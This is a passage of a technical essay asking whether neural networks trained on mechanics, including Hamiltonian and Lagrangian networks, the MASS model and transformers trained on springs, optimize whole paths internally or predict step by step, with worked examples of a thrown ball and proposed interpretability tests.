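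The gap widens when the path has more points, because each gradient step passes information only between neighbouring points. Greydanus's step-by-step program for the falling body makes 99 updates. The action-minimizing program takes 20,000 gradient steps on a path of 101 points, or about two million updates of single points. It needs thousands of steps because, with these settings, each one shrinks an error shaped like a single arch over the whole path by only about 0.03 per cent. The search also could not have started without the step-by-step solution, because Greydanus took the final height from it.

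Better search methods narrow the gap in computation between searching and applying the step-by-step rule. Strang and colleagues used a faster optimizer and ran most of their searches for 500 steps, although these searches started close to the answer. A network layer can also combine information from distant points at once, so an internal search would not have to be as slow as plain gradient descent. Even so, for next-state prediction, the search's extra computation would be worthwhile only if it improved accuracy, and here the step-by-step rule is already exact.

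Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of when internal search is worth its cost. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimization in total, and the cases it must prepare for fall into N kinds that each need a completely different policy. Let x be the number of bits of optimization that the trained network applies to each case itself, and f(x) the number that training spends on making it able to do so. The total for each case is

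(P − f(x))/N + x

Performance is highest where one more bit of internal search requires N more bits of optimization during training, where N is the number of different kinds of case. More varied cases therefore justify building more search into the model. For thrown balls, N is 1 because the same rule handles every launch speed. A network trained on many force laws faces more variety, but it may still be able to work out the force from the recent motion and then predict step by step.

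### Why next-state prediction supplies no endpoint

The action principle takes the end of the path as given, but in next-state prediction the end of the path is the unknown height. A network that output the next height with the lowest action would be wrong. In the sum above, the final height appears only in the kinetic energy of the last step, which is lowest when the ball does not move. After heights of 0 and 3.75 metres, the network would predict 3.75 again instead of 5. The continuous action has the same problem, because if the end of the path is free to vary, the action is stationary only when the ball arrives with zero momentum.

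To use the ordinary action for prediction, a network would first have to guess a later height, then fill in the path up to that point and check it against the heights it has already seen. Suppose it knows the heights at release and at half a second, and guesses that the ball will be 4 metres below the hand after two seconds. The filled-in path is then 2.75 metres above the hand at half a second, a metre below the height it saw. Raising the final height by 4 metres gives the right flight. The network would be revising its guess about the ending to fit the past, not trying to bring that ending about. A doubled action like Galley's avoids the guess, but a network would have to discover that action, which leads to the same equation of motion as the simpler rule.

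### Tasks that supply both ends

The case for internal search is stronger when the task itself includes the ending. A network might have to restore a missing stretch of a recording, for example, with the positions on either side of the gap as its input. For the ball there is still a short formula. If the gap lasts from 0 to T, the height at time t lies above the straight line between the two ends by

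½gt(T − t)

For the flight from hand to hand, the formula gives heights of 3.75 metres at half a second and 5 metres at one second. Every height during the flight depends on how the flight ends, but calculating it with the formula requires no search.

The double pendulum has no such simple formula, so a network would need either a learned approximation or some kind of search. The search could lower the action, or it could use a method mathematicians call shooting, which is to guess the initial velocity, calculate the motion step by step, and correct the guess according to how far the motion ends from the required position. With the ball, a launch speed of 8 metres per second puts it 4 metres below the hand after two seconds, and 12 puts it 4 metres above, so the next guess would be 10. A network that used shooting would be an internal optimizer, but its objective would be to reduce that distance,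 not the action.

Finding a light ray between two points is similar. Suppose a lamp is 1 metre above the surface of a pool and a target is 1 metre below it and 1 metre to the side. The law of refraction gives a ray's path directly from the direction in which it leaves the lamp. But finding the ray that reaches the target means solving a fourth-degree equation for the point where it enters the water. A natural way to find this point is to try different entry points and compare travel times, which leads to a point about 59 centimetres along the surface from the spot below the lamp. A network could also learn the entry point as a function from examples, because it varies smoothly with the positions of the lamp and target.

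An equilibrium shape, such as that of a hanging chain, has no order in time for a model to follow. The position of each link depends on both supports and on all the other links. A standard way to find the shape is to start with a rough guess and adjust it repeatedly, and a network with many similar layers could do something like this. A uniform chain has a known formula, so chains with different weights attached would better test whether a network does so.

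Engineering problems can require optimization more directly. In *Discrete mechanics and optimal control*, Ober-Blöbaum, Junge and Marsden (2011) discretize variational descriptions to plan the quickest path for a vehicle or the space mission that uses the least energy. The law of motion leaves a choice of controls, and the best choice is the one that minimizes time or energy. If the plan steers a real spacecraft, the optimization also helps it arrive. Predicting the ball's flight has no such effect on the ball, so the argument needs more than a variational law to get from optimizing to pursuing an end.

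A network might also have to predict the flights of spacecraft that engineers have planned this way. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people could require a process similar to human judgment, and predicting planned flights might likewise require a version of the planning. But the network would then optimize because the planners did, and the variational form of mechanics would not be an additional reason.

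### What whole-path optimization would leave in a network

All the methods give the same flight, so evidence of whole-path optimization has to come from the network's activations. Finding a quantity that the network's outputs minimize would not be enough. A commenter on *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* points out that one can rewrite any mapping from inputs to outputs as the minimization of some internal energy.

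A network that improved whole paths would encode the heights at many moments at once, and those heights would be wrong in the early layers. The action of the encoded path should fall from one layer to the next, with rapid zigzags disappearing early and broad errors lasting longest. After a rough first guess, the next four layers might look like rows of the table above.

Finding the action encoded in a network would not by itself show that the network is optimizing. For a ball thrown at speed v and caught at the same height, the action of the true flight is −v³/(3g), so a sufficiently flexible probe could calculate it from an encoded launch speed. Researchers would need to find the actions of other paths that the network evaluated and discarded. However, a search can also work without encoding the action. The program in the table only averages neighbouring heights and adds 1.25, so it is debatable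 whether it represents an objective, as it is for the repeated averaging that finds a square root.

Interventions would distinguish the methods more clearly. The table below gives their expected results for a network that fills in a path between two given endpoints.

| Intervention or test | Step-by-step calculation from a launch speed | Descent on the action | Solver for any stationary path |
|---|---|---|---|
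| Raise the encoded height at 1 s by 1 m partway through | Later heights stay wrong | Later layers undo the change | Later layers undo the change |
| Raise the encoded final height by 1 m | No earlier height changes | Height at 1 s rises by 0.5 m | Height at 1 s rises by 0.5 m |
| Fill in four seconds of the spring's motion | Correct | Moves away from the true path | Correct |

With the two-height rule, changing the height at one second from 5 to 6 metres makes the next two heights 5.75 and 3 metres instead of 3.75 and 0. A search would correct the changed height if enough layers remained. Changing the final height is a less decisive test, because a network that used the direct formula for the gap would respond as a search would. So would a network that used shooting, if the change came before it had fixed the launch speed.

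The spring test relies on the spring's four-second path being a saddle point of the action. If a program divides this path into half-second intervals and moves each position by a tenth of the derivative at every step of gradient descent, an error in the shape of a single arch grows by about 2 per cent per step and is seven times as large after 100 steps. A network that worked this way would predict less accurately with more layers of search. It would do well on gaps shorter than half a cycle, where the true path is a minimum, so researchers would have to test longer gaps.

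Success on the longer gaps would show that the model isn't strictly minimizing the action, but it could still be optimizing over the whole path. For example, it could reduce the sum of the squared derivatives of the action, which is zero at every stationary path, whether a minimum or a saddle. To distinguish this from a step-by-step calculation, researchers would have to rely on the other interventions and on finding successive versions of the same path inside the model.

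They would also have to check that those versions are guesses about the same times. Regis shows that the step-by-step rule for a moving body has the same form as gradient descent with momentum, a training method in which each update includes part of the previous one. The rule descends the potential energy, and without damping it never settles. Someone who found this update in a network could therefore mistake a simulation of a swinging weight for a search for its lowest point. Each update in the simulation gives the weight's position at a later time, rather than a better answer to the same question, as it would in a search.

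## Neural networks that learn a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian

Some researchers build mechanics into the network. The network outputs a single number that serves as the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian, and a fixed formula turns that number's derivatives into a prediction. Because this quantity is built in, researchers don't have to probe the network to find out whether it is there. Such networks are therefore the most favourable case for the idea that learning least-action physics leads to optimization, but the standard designs still predict step by step.

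### One prediction from a learned Hamiltonian

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced the Hamiltonian version in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019). Take the one-kilogram ball half a second after release, when its height is 3.75 metres and its momentum is 5. Suppose that training has gone perfectly, so that the network computes H = p²/2 + 10y. One prediction then goes as follows:

1. The network receives the height and the momentum and outputs 12.5 + 37.5 = 50.
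2. Automatic differentiation, a standard way to compute the slopes of a program's output, gives ∂H/∂p = 5 and ∂H/∂y = 10.
3. Hamilton's equations, dy/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂y, turn the slopes into rates. The ball is rising at 5 metres per second, and its momentum is falling by 10 per second.
4. A numerical integrator uses the rates to step forward. A tenth of a second later, the height is 4.2 metres and the momentum is 4.

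The program then repeats these steps from the new state. The integrator, a Runge–Kutta method, calculates the rates at the current state and at three trial states within the time step. For the ball, the upward speeds are 5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4, and their average, with the middle two counted twice, is 4.5. The integrator averages the rates from all four states instead of treating the trial states as candidates and choosing the best one.

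The value 50 has no effect on the prediction. If the network added 1,000 to every output, the slopes would not change. In Greydanus and colleagues' experiments, the learned quantity differed from the true energy by a constant.

Using a Hamiltonian is also different from minimizing it. If a weight on a spring starts at rest at a displacement of 1, a program that minimized H would move it to the centre and leave it there at rest. Hamilton's equations instead move the state at right angles to the slope of H, so H stays constant and the weight oscillates forever. Greydanus and colleagues also suggest moving the state up the slope to see what would happen if the system had an extra joule of energy.

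Training minimizes the error in the predicted rates. For each recorded moment, the loss is

(∂H/∂p − dy/dt)² + (∂H/∂y + dp/dt)²

where dy/dt and dp/dt are the observed rates. The loss treats every moment separately, so a training set could consist of unconnected snapshots from thousands of different flights. It contains no action, and once training ends, nothing minimizes the loss either.

Greydanus and colleagues compared this design with a plain network that outputs the rates directly. Trained on 25 noisy trajectories of a spring, both networks fitted the rates about equally well, but the plain network's predicted motion gradually gained or lost energy. With data from a real pendulum, the Hamiltonian network kept its energy roughly constant even though friction was slowing the pendulum. A model can therefore conserve a quantity because of its design rather than its data.

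### One prediction from a learned Lagrangian

A Hamiltonian network needs momenta as inputs, but recordings usually contain velocities. A ball's momentum is just its velocity times its mass, but in a double pendulum the momentum of each arm depends on the motion of both. Cranmer and colleagues avoided the problem by having the network output a Lagrangian, which takes positions and velocities as inputs.

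To get an acceleration out of it, they expanded the left side of the Euler–Lagrange equation with the chain rule:

(∂²L/∂v²)(dv/dt) + (∂²L/∂y∂v)v = ∂L/∂y

Solving for the acceleration gives

dv/dt = (∂²L/∂v²)⁻¹ [∂L/∂y − (∂²L/∂y∂v)v]

With several coordinates, ∂²L/∂v² is a matrix, and the program has to invert it. As before, training reduces the error in the predicted rates, which here are accelerations, and an integrator computes the motion from them.

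Suppose a network has learned L = ½v² − 10y + yv for the ball. The last term is the time derivative of ½y², so it doesn't affect the motion. At a height of 3.75 metres and a speed of 5, ∂L/∂y is −5, the mixed derivative times v is 5, and ∂²L/∂v² is 1. The formula gives (−5 − 5)/1 = −10, the correct acceleration.

Multiplying this Lagrangian by −3 changes the bracket to 30 and ∂²L/∂v² to −3, so the acceleration is still −10. The real flight now has the greatest action of all flights between its endpoints, but the training error is unchanged. Training on accelerations therefore does not push a network toward learning a quantity that the motion minimizes. With this Lagrangian, the path in Greydanus's action-minimizing program would diverge from the parabola.

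Cranmer and colleagues trained the Lagrangian network and a plain network on the double pendulum, and the two had almost the same training loss. Over 100 time steps, the average error in the energy of the predicted motion was 8 per cent of the maximum potential energy for the plain network and 0.4 per cent for the Lagrangian network. They also tested a particle moving so fast that its momentum is not proportional to its velocity. A Hamiltonian network failed when given velocity but succeeded when given momentum, while the Lagrangian network succeeded with velocity.

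The second derivatives make training delicate. The ReLU, a common activation function, consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the formula's inverse doesn't exist. *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks* (Hamzaogullari and Ozakin, 2026) adds a penalty for second derivatives with unphysical signs. In ordinary mechanics ∂²L/∂v² plays the role of mass, so the penalty can exclude a Lagrangian with its sign reversed, which the accelerations alone cannot do.

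*Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) applies the method to geodesics, the paths of freely falling bodies in curved spacetime, around a black hole. Physicists often introduce a geodesic as a path of stationary length, which makes this one of the problems in mechanics most like route-finding. But the network doesn't have to find a route between two places, because it uses the same acceleration formula that Cranmer and colleagues used for the pendulum.

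### Where the advantage comes from

These networks often predict better than plain ones. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues tested whether the variational structure is the reason in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022), by separating the properties that a Hamiltonian network combines. They trained networks on pendulums and springs with several links and made predictions 20 times as long as the training sequences.

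Energy conservation did not explain the advantage. Among networks with the same error in their predicted motion, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than plain ones. A Hamiltonian network conserves the quantity it has learned, but training fits only the slopes of that quantity, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in value as the state changes.

Hamiltonian structure alone did not explain the performance gap either. An equation of motion can have this structure even if no part of the network outputs a Hamiltonian, so Gruver and colleagues penalized a plain network for departing from it. The penalty did not consistently improve the network's long predictions. They closed most of the gap with a much simpler change. They built in the fact that velocity is the rate of change of position, so the plain network had to learn only the acceleration.

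A gap remained for pendulums described by angles, where the Hamiltonian is easier to learn because it has far fewer terms than the equations of motion. The gap disappeared for springs in ordinary x and y coordinates, where the two are about equally complicated. This supports one part of the compression argument, that a short variational description can help a network learn. But the help comes from differentiating a simple function, which involves no search.

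Gruver and colleagues also tested Hamiltonian networks on simulated robots that touch the ground and move under their own power. These networks did worse than plain ones on every robot, because the robots' motion does not have the form that the Hamiltonian design imposes.

More recently, *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026) compared a Hamiltonian network with a plain network that had nearly the same number of weights and used the same data and integrator. After about 16 swings of a pendulum, the plain network's energy had drifted 42 times as far as the Hamiltonian network's. The Hamiltonian network's drift levelled off within the first swing, whereas Gruver and colleagues had found that drift kept growing in both kinds of network.

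The choice of system may explain the disagreement. The state of a single pendulum is two numbers, so keeping the learned energy constant confines it to a curve. If that curve lies close to the true one, the true energy can't drift far. With several links, keeping the learned energy constant still leaves the state a much larger region to move through. Kemunto and colleagues found a smaller advantage, a factor of 8, for a body in orbit. Neither of their networks had the relation between position and velocity built in, so their study did not test whether building it in would have allowed the plain network to match the other.

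They also replaced the Runge–Kutta integrator with a version of the Störmer–Verlet rule, which follows from a discretized action. The energy drifted more than before. The rule's guarantees require a Hamiltonian that splits into a kinetic part and a potential part, and nothing constrained the learned Hamiltonian to have that form.

In *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) point out that a network can preserve Hamiltonian structure and still represent the energy inaccurately, because ordinary networks learn smooth functions more readily than finely detailed ones. Their network computes the energy as a sum of separate terms for the interactions between parts of a system, which improves long predictions.

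### Learned Lagrangians without stationary action

A network can learn a Lagrangian for motion under constraints that the principle of stationary action does not cover, such as rolling without slipping. In *Lagrangian neural networks for nonholonomic mechanics*, Díaz, Salomone and Zuccalli (2025) extended the acceleration formula to include the forces that maintain such constraints. They then trained networks on several systems, including a rolling wheel and a dog chasing a man, using 500 trajectories for each.

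The modified networks kept to the constraints much better than the standard ones. They still output a Lagrangian and differentiate it, though the real motion does not make the corresponding action stationary. In the model, the dog's chase is a constraint on velocities that the researchers supplied. Nothing in the network represents catching the man, even though the dog's behaviour looks purposeful.

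There is at least one method in which prediction from a learned Lagrangian does involve optimization. Zhornyak, Forgoston and Hsieh describe it in *Learned Lagrangian Models of PDEs via Euler-Lagrange Residual Minimization* (2026). Their program guesses the next state, draws a smooth curve from the known states to the guess, and measures how far that curve departs from the Euler–Lagrange equation:

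R = d/dt(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂y

The program adds up R² over the curve and revises the guess to reduce the total. After a set number of revisions, it moves on to the next time step. The method also works for waves, where the program revises many small overlapping patches of space and time instead of solving for the whole wave at once.

This search meets the criteria for internal optimization if the solver counts as part of the model. It uses the score to improve a series of candidate states, and a different learned Lagrangian would result in a different final state. But training produced only the Lagrangian, and the researchers wrote the search. The search's objective is to make the next short stretch of motion obey the learned law, so it needs no information about where the motion ends.

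The score also differs from the action. Multiplying the Lagrangian by −3 multiplies the score, R², by 9 but doesn't move its minimum, so this search still finds the right motion where descent on the action would fail. Zhornyak and colleagues found that simple gradient descent was not good enough, so they used a form of Newton's method, which takes the curvature of the score into account.

### Descent on the action itself

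Strang and colleagues wrote down the known Lagrangian for each of their six systems instead of learning it, and they used no neural network. They minimized the discretized action by gradient descent, with both ends of the path fixed. The table gives the mean squared difference from the reference path, in each system's own units, and the reduction in the square root of that value, which is the typical error.

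| System | Squared error at start | Squared error at end | Typical error smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling body | 630 | 0.352 | 42 |
| Pendulum | 0.118 | 0.0120 | 3 |
| Double pendulum | 0.170 | 0.00322 | 7 |
| Three bodies under gravity | 0.00974 | 0.00000574 | 41 |
| Gas | 0.0000309 | 0.00000280 | 3 |
| Inner planets | 1.50 × 10²⁰ | 7.12 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |

For the planets, the typical error fell from about 12 million kilometres to about 840,000, which is roughly twice the distance from the Earth to the Moon but small compared with the orbits. Since most of the searches started from noisy copies of the right answers, the table mainly shows how well descent improves a path that is already roughly right. Greydanus started from a random path only for the falling body. Razdan and colleagues have since repeated the exercise for a projectile.

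Strang and colleagues used the noisy copies to stop searches from drifting to paths with a different energy, as the pendulum's did. They had tried other remedies first:

- They held extra points fixed near each end. This set the starting and finishing velocities, but the middle of the path barely changed unless they fixed large stretches of it.
- They penalized any difference from the correct total energy. This worked to some extent, but one has to know the initial velocity to calculate that energy.
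- They penalized changes in energy along the path. This did not help and sometimes made matters worse.

The last remedy could hardly have worked, because the pendulum also conserves its energy on the unwanted path. A step-by-step method avoids these problems because the initial velocity already selects one motion. Strang and colleagues also justify minimizing the action by saying that paths of stationary action are almost always paths of least action, but this isn't true of long paths in oscillating systems.

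Their program is the clearest example in this literature of optimizing a whole path, but the researchers wrote the search themselves, so it did not come from learning to predict motion.

### A reinforcement learner with a Lagrangian inside

Researchers have also put a Lagrangian network inside a system that has a goal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Lagrangian Neural Networks into the Dyna Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a program to balance a pendulum upright by applying a torque. They used Dyna, a method in which the program practises on a learned model of the world as well as in the world itself.

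The Lagrangian network is the model of the world. It receives the pendulum's angle q and angular velocity v, and the acceleration formula now includes the torque a:

dv/dt = (∂²L/∂v²)⁻¹ [a + ∂L/∂q − (∂²L/∂q∂v)v]

An integrator turns the acceleration into the next state, and many such steps provide simulated practice. A separate policy network chooses the torques, and a further network estimates how much reward will follow. The reward for each step is

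r = −(q² + 0.1v² + 0.001a²)

with q measured from the upright position. A pendulum balanced at rest with no torque earns 0, the highest possible reward. One that hangs straight down at rest earns about −9.9 per step.

An accurate model of the physics helped the learner reach its goal sooner. With the Lagrangian model, it reached a total reward of about −200 after 28,500 to 30,000 time steps, depending on how Das and colleagues trained the model. It needed about 36,500 steps when the model was an ordinary network under physical constraints, and nearly 90,000 with no model.

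The goal of balancing came from the reward, however, not from the physics. The acceleration formula is the same whether the pendulum balances, swings or hangs. If the reward were for hanging straight down instead, the policy network would have to learn different torques, but the correct Lagrangian would not change. Even the policy network doesn't need to search when it acts, because it can map an angle and a velocity directly to a torque. The reward explains why training favoured balancing, but we would have to look inside the policy network to find out whether it represents that outcome.

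### MASS and the choice between two mechanics

In all the systems so far, researchers decided in advance how to turn the learned function into a motion. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) presents MASS, a model that learns both a scalar function and how to combine its derivatives to get the motion. The paper tests whether copies of MASS with different random starting weights, the "scientists" of the title, arrive at the same theory.

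For each physical system, a small network takes the position x and velocity v and outputs a number φ. A fixed layer then builds candidate terms for the acceleration from four vectors (x, v, ∂φ/∂x and ∂φ/∂v) and six matrices (the three kinds of second derivative of φ and their inverses). Each term is one of the vectors, either alone or multiplied by one or two matrices, which gives 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 terms. The final layer adds these up with learned weights that are the same for all the physical systems.

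Training minimizes the error in the predicted accelerations, with a penalty that favours few terms. For the spring with unit mass, whose acceleration is −x, several simple rules would give exactly the right acceleration.

| Rule for the acceleration | A scalar φ that makes it correct |
|---|---|
| −x | Any |
| −∂φ/∂x | ½v² + ½x², the Hamiltonian |
| (∂²φ/∂v²)⁻¹ ∂φ/∂x | ½v² − ½x², the Lagrangian |

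MASS did not converge on any of these. Even after training on the spring alone, one copy spread most of its weight over 42 terms. Many of these terms were interchangeable because the second derivatives of such a simple scalar are constants.

Fu and colleagues then trained copies from 1,000 random seeds on a growing set of systems. They began with the spring and added a pendulum, a body under gravity, a relativistic spring and two invented variations on it, training for 10,000 steps after each addition. They counted a copy as correct if its squared error stayed below 0.005 on every system it had seen. The number of correct copies fell at every stage, though some that had failed on an easy system recovered after training on harder ones. The number of important terms also fell as they added systems, but was still above six at the end.

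To classify what a copy had learned, they fitted its scalar with a combination of the kinetic energy T and the potential energy V:

φ ≈ c₁T + c₂V

A theory counted as Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign, and as Lagrangian if their signs were opposite. Over 90 per cent of the copies learned a Hamiltonian theory for the spring and the pendulum, but most learned a Lagrangian one for the body under gravity and the systems after it.

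They also tested whether the whole calculation matched either theory. For the Lagrangian, they measured how well the network's 172 weighted terms could be regrouped into the acceleration formula's two terms, which they calculated from the network's own scalar. For the Hamiltonian, the target was the single term −∂φ/∂x. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and scores are averaged over the correct copies.

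| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| Invented system α | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Invented system β | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The regrouping is flexible, but it does not work for every target. When Fu and colleagues used two randomly chosen terms as the target, the score was typically below zero. They conclude that Lagrangian mechanics is the only accurate theory MASS can learn.

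### How much the MASS result supports

The sign test is crude because it gives one of two labels even to a scalar that resembles neither theory. For example, a copy with φ = 2T − 0.01V counts as Lagrangian although φ is almost pure kinetic energy. Fu and colleagues report that many of the scalars are near the border between the two types.

On the simplest systems, the test may also measure a property of the scalar that doesn't affect the predictions. The Hamiltonian rule −∂φ/∂x uses only the part of the scalar that depends on position, so reversing the sign of the kinetic part would change the label from Hamiltonian to Lagrangian without changing any acceleration. The 90 per cent figure could therefore reflect the starting weights or the penalties as much as the physics.

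The choice of coordinates explains part of the later shift. MASS receives velocities, but a Hamiltonian is defined in terms of momenta. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates "forbid" an accurate Hamiltonian description and call the shift "not extremely surprising". But for a body of unit mass under ordinary gravity, velocity and momentum are the same number, so the Hamiltonian rule still works. Most copies had already changed label by that point, and the coordinates can't explain those earlier changes.

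Fu and colleagues give the Lagrangian of the relativistic spring as √(1 − v²) − ½x². The square root needs a minus sign in front of it. Without one, the acceleration formula makes the weight accelerate away from the centre. This may be only a misprint, but the classification depends on getting such signs right.

The scores for the relativistic spring are nearly equal because a system with one coordinate can satisfy both formulas. With one coordinate, any acceleration that depends on position and velocity is minus the x-derivative of some function. The relativistic spring's acceleration is −x(1 − v²)^(3/2), so φ = ½x²(1 − v²)^(3/2) satisfies the Hamiltonian rule exactly, although this φ is not the energy. A single equation of motion also always has a Lagrangian. A good match to either formula in one dimension is therefore weak evidence of which theory a network has learned.

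The double pendulum is better evidence because it has two coordinates, and most pairs of accelerations are not the derivatives of a single function in this way. The Lagrangian formula describes what MASS computes much better than the simple Hamiltonian rule does (0.97 versus 0.73). This doesn't show that training would have led to a Lagrangian without the researchers' help, since they supplied the scalar, its derivatives and the matrix inverses.

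A good match also doesn't mean that the formula is visible in the weights. Fu and colleagues examined one copy of MASS after it had learned four systems. All the important terms were matrices multiplied by the position x, and none contained ∂φ/∂x, which the Lagrangian formula requires. They suspect that this was left over from learning the spring, where the acceleration is −x. The order of training affects what a copy computes, since terms with ∂φ/∂x and the velocity became more important when they trained on harder systems first.

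The list of 172 terms matters more to the question of optimization than any of the scores, because every term depends only on the position and velocity at one moment. None contains the action, an earlier or later state, or a second candidate path, so MASS had no way to express whole-path optimization. It selected between two formulas for the present acceleration, and a Runge–Kutta integrator then advanced the double pendulum one step at a time. To be able to compare paths even in principle, a network would have to process many moments at once, as transformers do when they receive a whole sequence of positions with no mechanics built in.

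## What transformers trained on motion compute

A transformer turns each item in a sequence, such as a ball's height at each moment, into a list of activations, which its layers then update. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position in the sequence a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer calculates the next item from the activations at the latest position. Because of attention, this calculation can use the whole recorded path, whereas MASS could use only the present position and velocity. With enough layers, a transformer could in principle encode several possible motions and improve them from one layer to the next.

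Most researchers who have studied transformers on motion data trained them to predict the next state, without supplying a Hamiltonian, Lagrangian or integrator. They then tried to work out how the transformers made their predictions.

### An exact step for a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on the motion of a weight on a spring without friction. Each network predicted the next pair of position and velocity from up to 65 earlier pairs. The frequency ω and the time step Δt differed between series, so the network had to infer them from the earlier entries. The networks had one to five layers and between 2 and 32 activations per entry.

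Kantamneni and colleagues compared three methods that the networks might be using:

- A linear multistep method combines the states at several recent moments with their rates of change.
- A Taylor expansion starts from the latest state and adds corrections for its rate of change, for the rate at which that rate changes, and so on.
- The matrix exponential multiplies the latest state by a two-by-two table of numbers that carries it exactly one step forward.

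For this spring, the matrix exponential amounts to

x(n+1) = x(n) cos(ωΔt) + (v(n)/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v(n+1) = v(n) cos(ωΔt) − ωx(n) sin(ωΔt)

Suppose ω is 1 and the weight starts at rest at a displacement of 1. After one second its position is 0.54, and a Taylor expansion with three corrections gives 0.5. After three seconds its position is −0.99, but the same expansion gives −3.5. Some time steps in the training data were almost as long as a full cycle, so a network that relied on such an approximation would often have made large errors.

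Each method needs an intermediate quantity that is neither an input nor an output. For the matrix exponential, this is the table itself, whose entries come from the sine and cosine of ωΔt. To decide whether a network uses a method, Kantamneni and colleagues applied four criteria, which they had developed on the simpler task of predicting y = wx from examples:

1. A probe can read the intermediate from the activations.
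2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variation in some of the activations.
4. If one replaces those activations with values calculated from the intermediate, the network still predicts the motion, and altering the intermediate alters the prediction to match.

The table gives one result for each criterion. R² is the share of variation that a probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect.

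| Result | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The standard in the last row is easy to meet, because guessing here means always predicting the average of the data. But after the replacement, errors were about ten times smaller for the matrix exponential than for the other two methods. When Kantamneni and colleagues changed the time step or the frequency in the intermediate, predictions also followed the change best with the matrix exponential.

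The other two methods still scored well above zero on the first three criteria. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and probed those. The multistep and Taylor intermediates were about as easy to decode from the artificial activations as from the real ones. They were probably decodable only because they are related to the matrix exponential, which the network does use.

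All three candidate methods compute the next state from present or recent ones. The study did not test whole-path optimization, and Kantamneni and colleagues say they cannot rule out other methods working alongside the matrix exponential. Two details of the study are indirect evidence against the simplest version of whole-path optimization. First, the replacement activations contained only the entries of the update table, so where the replacement worked, the network did not need candidate paths or their actions at that point in its calculation. Second, the average time step was half a cycle, so most recordings were far too long for descent on the action to find the correct motion, though a solver for any stationary path could have found it.

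The evidence for any of the methods is much weaker with friction. The best encoding of the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, barely above the multistep method's 0.51. The matrix exponential explained at most 16 per cent of the variation in the activations, and all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the networks used a method not on their list. But friction may not be why the evidence is weaker, because the experiments with friction also used shorter time steps, at most a thirteenth of a cycle, and approximate methods work well at that length.

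Transformers trained only on lightly damped springs, which oscillate as they slow down, could predict heavily damped ones, which return to rest without oscillating. The solutions look different, but both come from the same equation of motion. This suggests that the networks had learned something closer to the equation than to the solution for one case. A network that searched for paths using the right law might generalize in the same way, so the result does not show whether these networks searched.

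### Reconstructing the state from past positions

A network that receives positions without velocities needs at least two positions to predict the next one. The rule for the thrown ball multiplies the latest height by 2 and the one before by −1. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the simplest possible transformer, a single attention mechanism (or head) followed by multiplication by one number, cannot apply this rule. Attention weights are always positive, so the coefficients of the two past positions must have the same sign.

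The network was tested on a lightly damped spring, measured 25 times a second. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the correct coefficients are about −0.44 and −0.98, and the network reproduced the motion. With a stiffness of 500, they are about 1.24 and −0.98, and the network failed to reproduce it. Adding a second attention head fixed the problem, because the network could then give the two heads' outputs opposite signs. The network is small enough that its architecture shows how it makes predictions. It computes a weighted sum of past positions, so it cannot be running a search.

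Past positions can also stand in for unrecorded variables, a technique physicists call delay embedding. Duthé and colleagues simulated two masses joined by springs and gave the network the position of only one of them. With three past positions, the network missed the system's two natural frequencies, and with four it found both. The full state consists of two positions and two velocities, so four measurements of one mass's position can replace the full state.

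In another experiment, Duthé and colleagues used the Van der Pol oscillator, a system that settles into a steady rhythm whatever its starting point. Given both position and velocity, a one-layer transformer with five past states did no better than an ordinary network that saw only the current state. When the inputs included only position, the transformer did much better than the ordinary network. The history made up for the missing velocity, and there was no sign that it helped the transformer in any other way.

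Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, studied a less direct use of history. They trained two-layer transformers on one variable of one system, then asked them to predict a different system without further training. Over many pairs of systems, the networks did better than simple baselines such as predicting the average. They appear to have estimated a transfer operator, which can be treated here as a table of how often the system moves from one region of its state space to another. If region A led to region B nine times out of ten in the recording, the network would predict B with a probability of 0.9 when the system is in A.

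Two results support this account. The table implied by a network's predictions had nearly the same dominant timescales as the true one, and the error shrank in inverse proportion to the length of the recording, as expected if the network counts transitions. The networks also used delay embedding. Their predictions effectively depended on more past values when the hidden system had more dimensions, even though the networks saw only one variable.

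With this method, the network uses the whole recording to infer how the system tends to move, then predicts a single next value without optimizing a path. The method also works for systems that settle onto attractors, which do not occur in frictionless mechanics, so it does not depend on a least-action law. However, the evidence comes mainly from the networks' outputs, and Bao and colleagues did not confirm the mechanism by changing activations.

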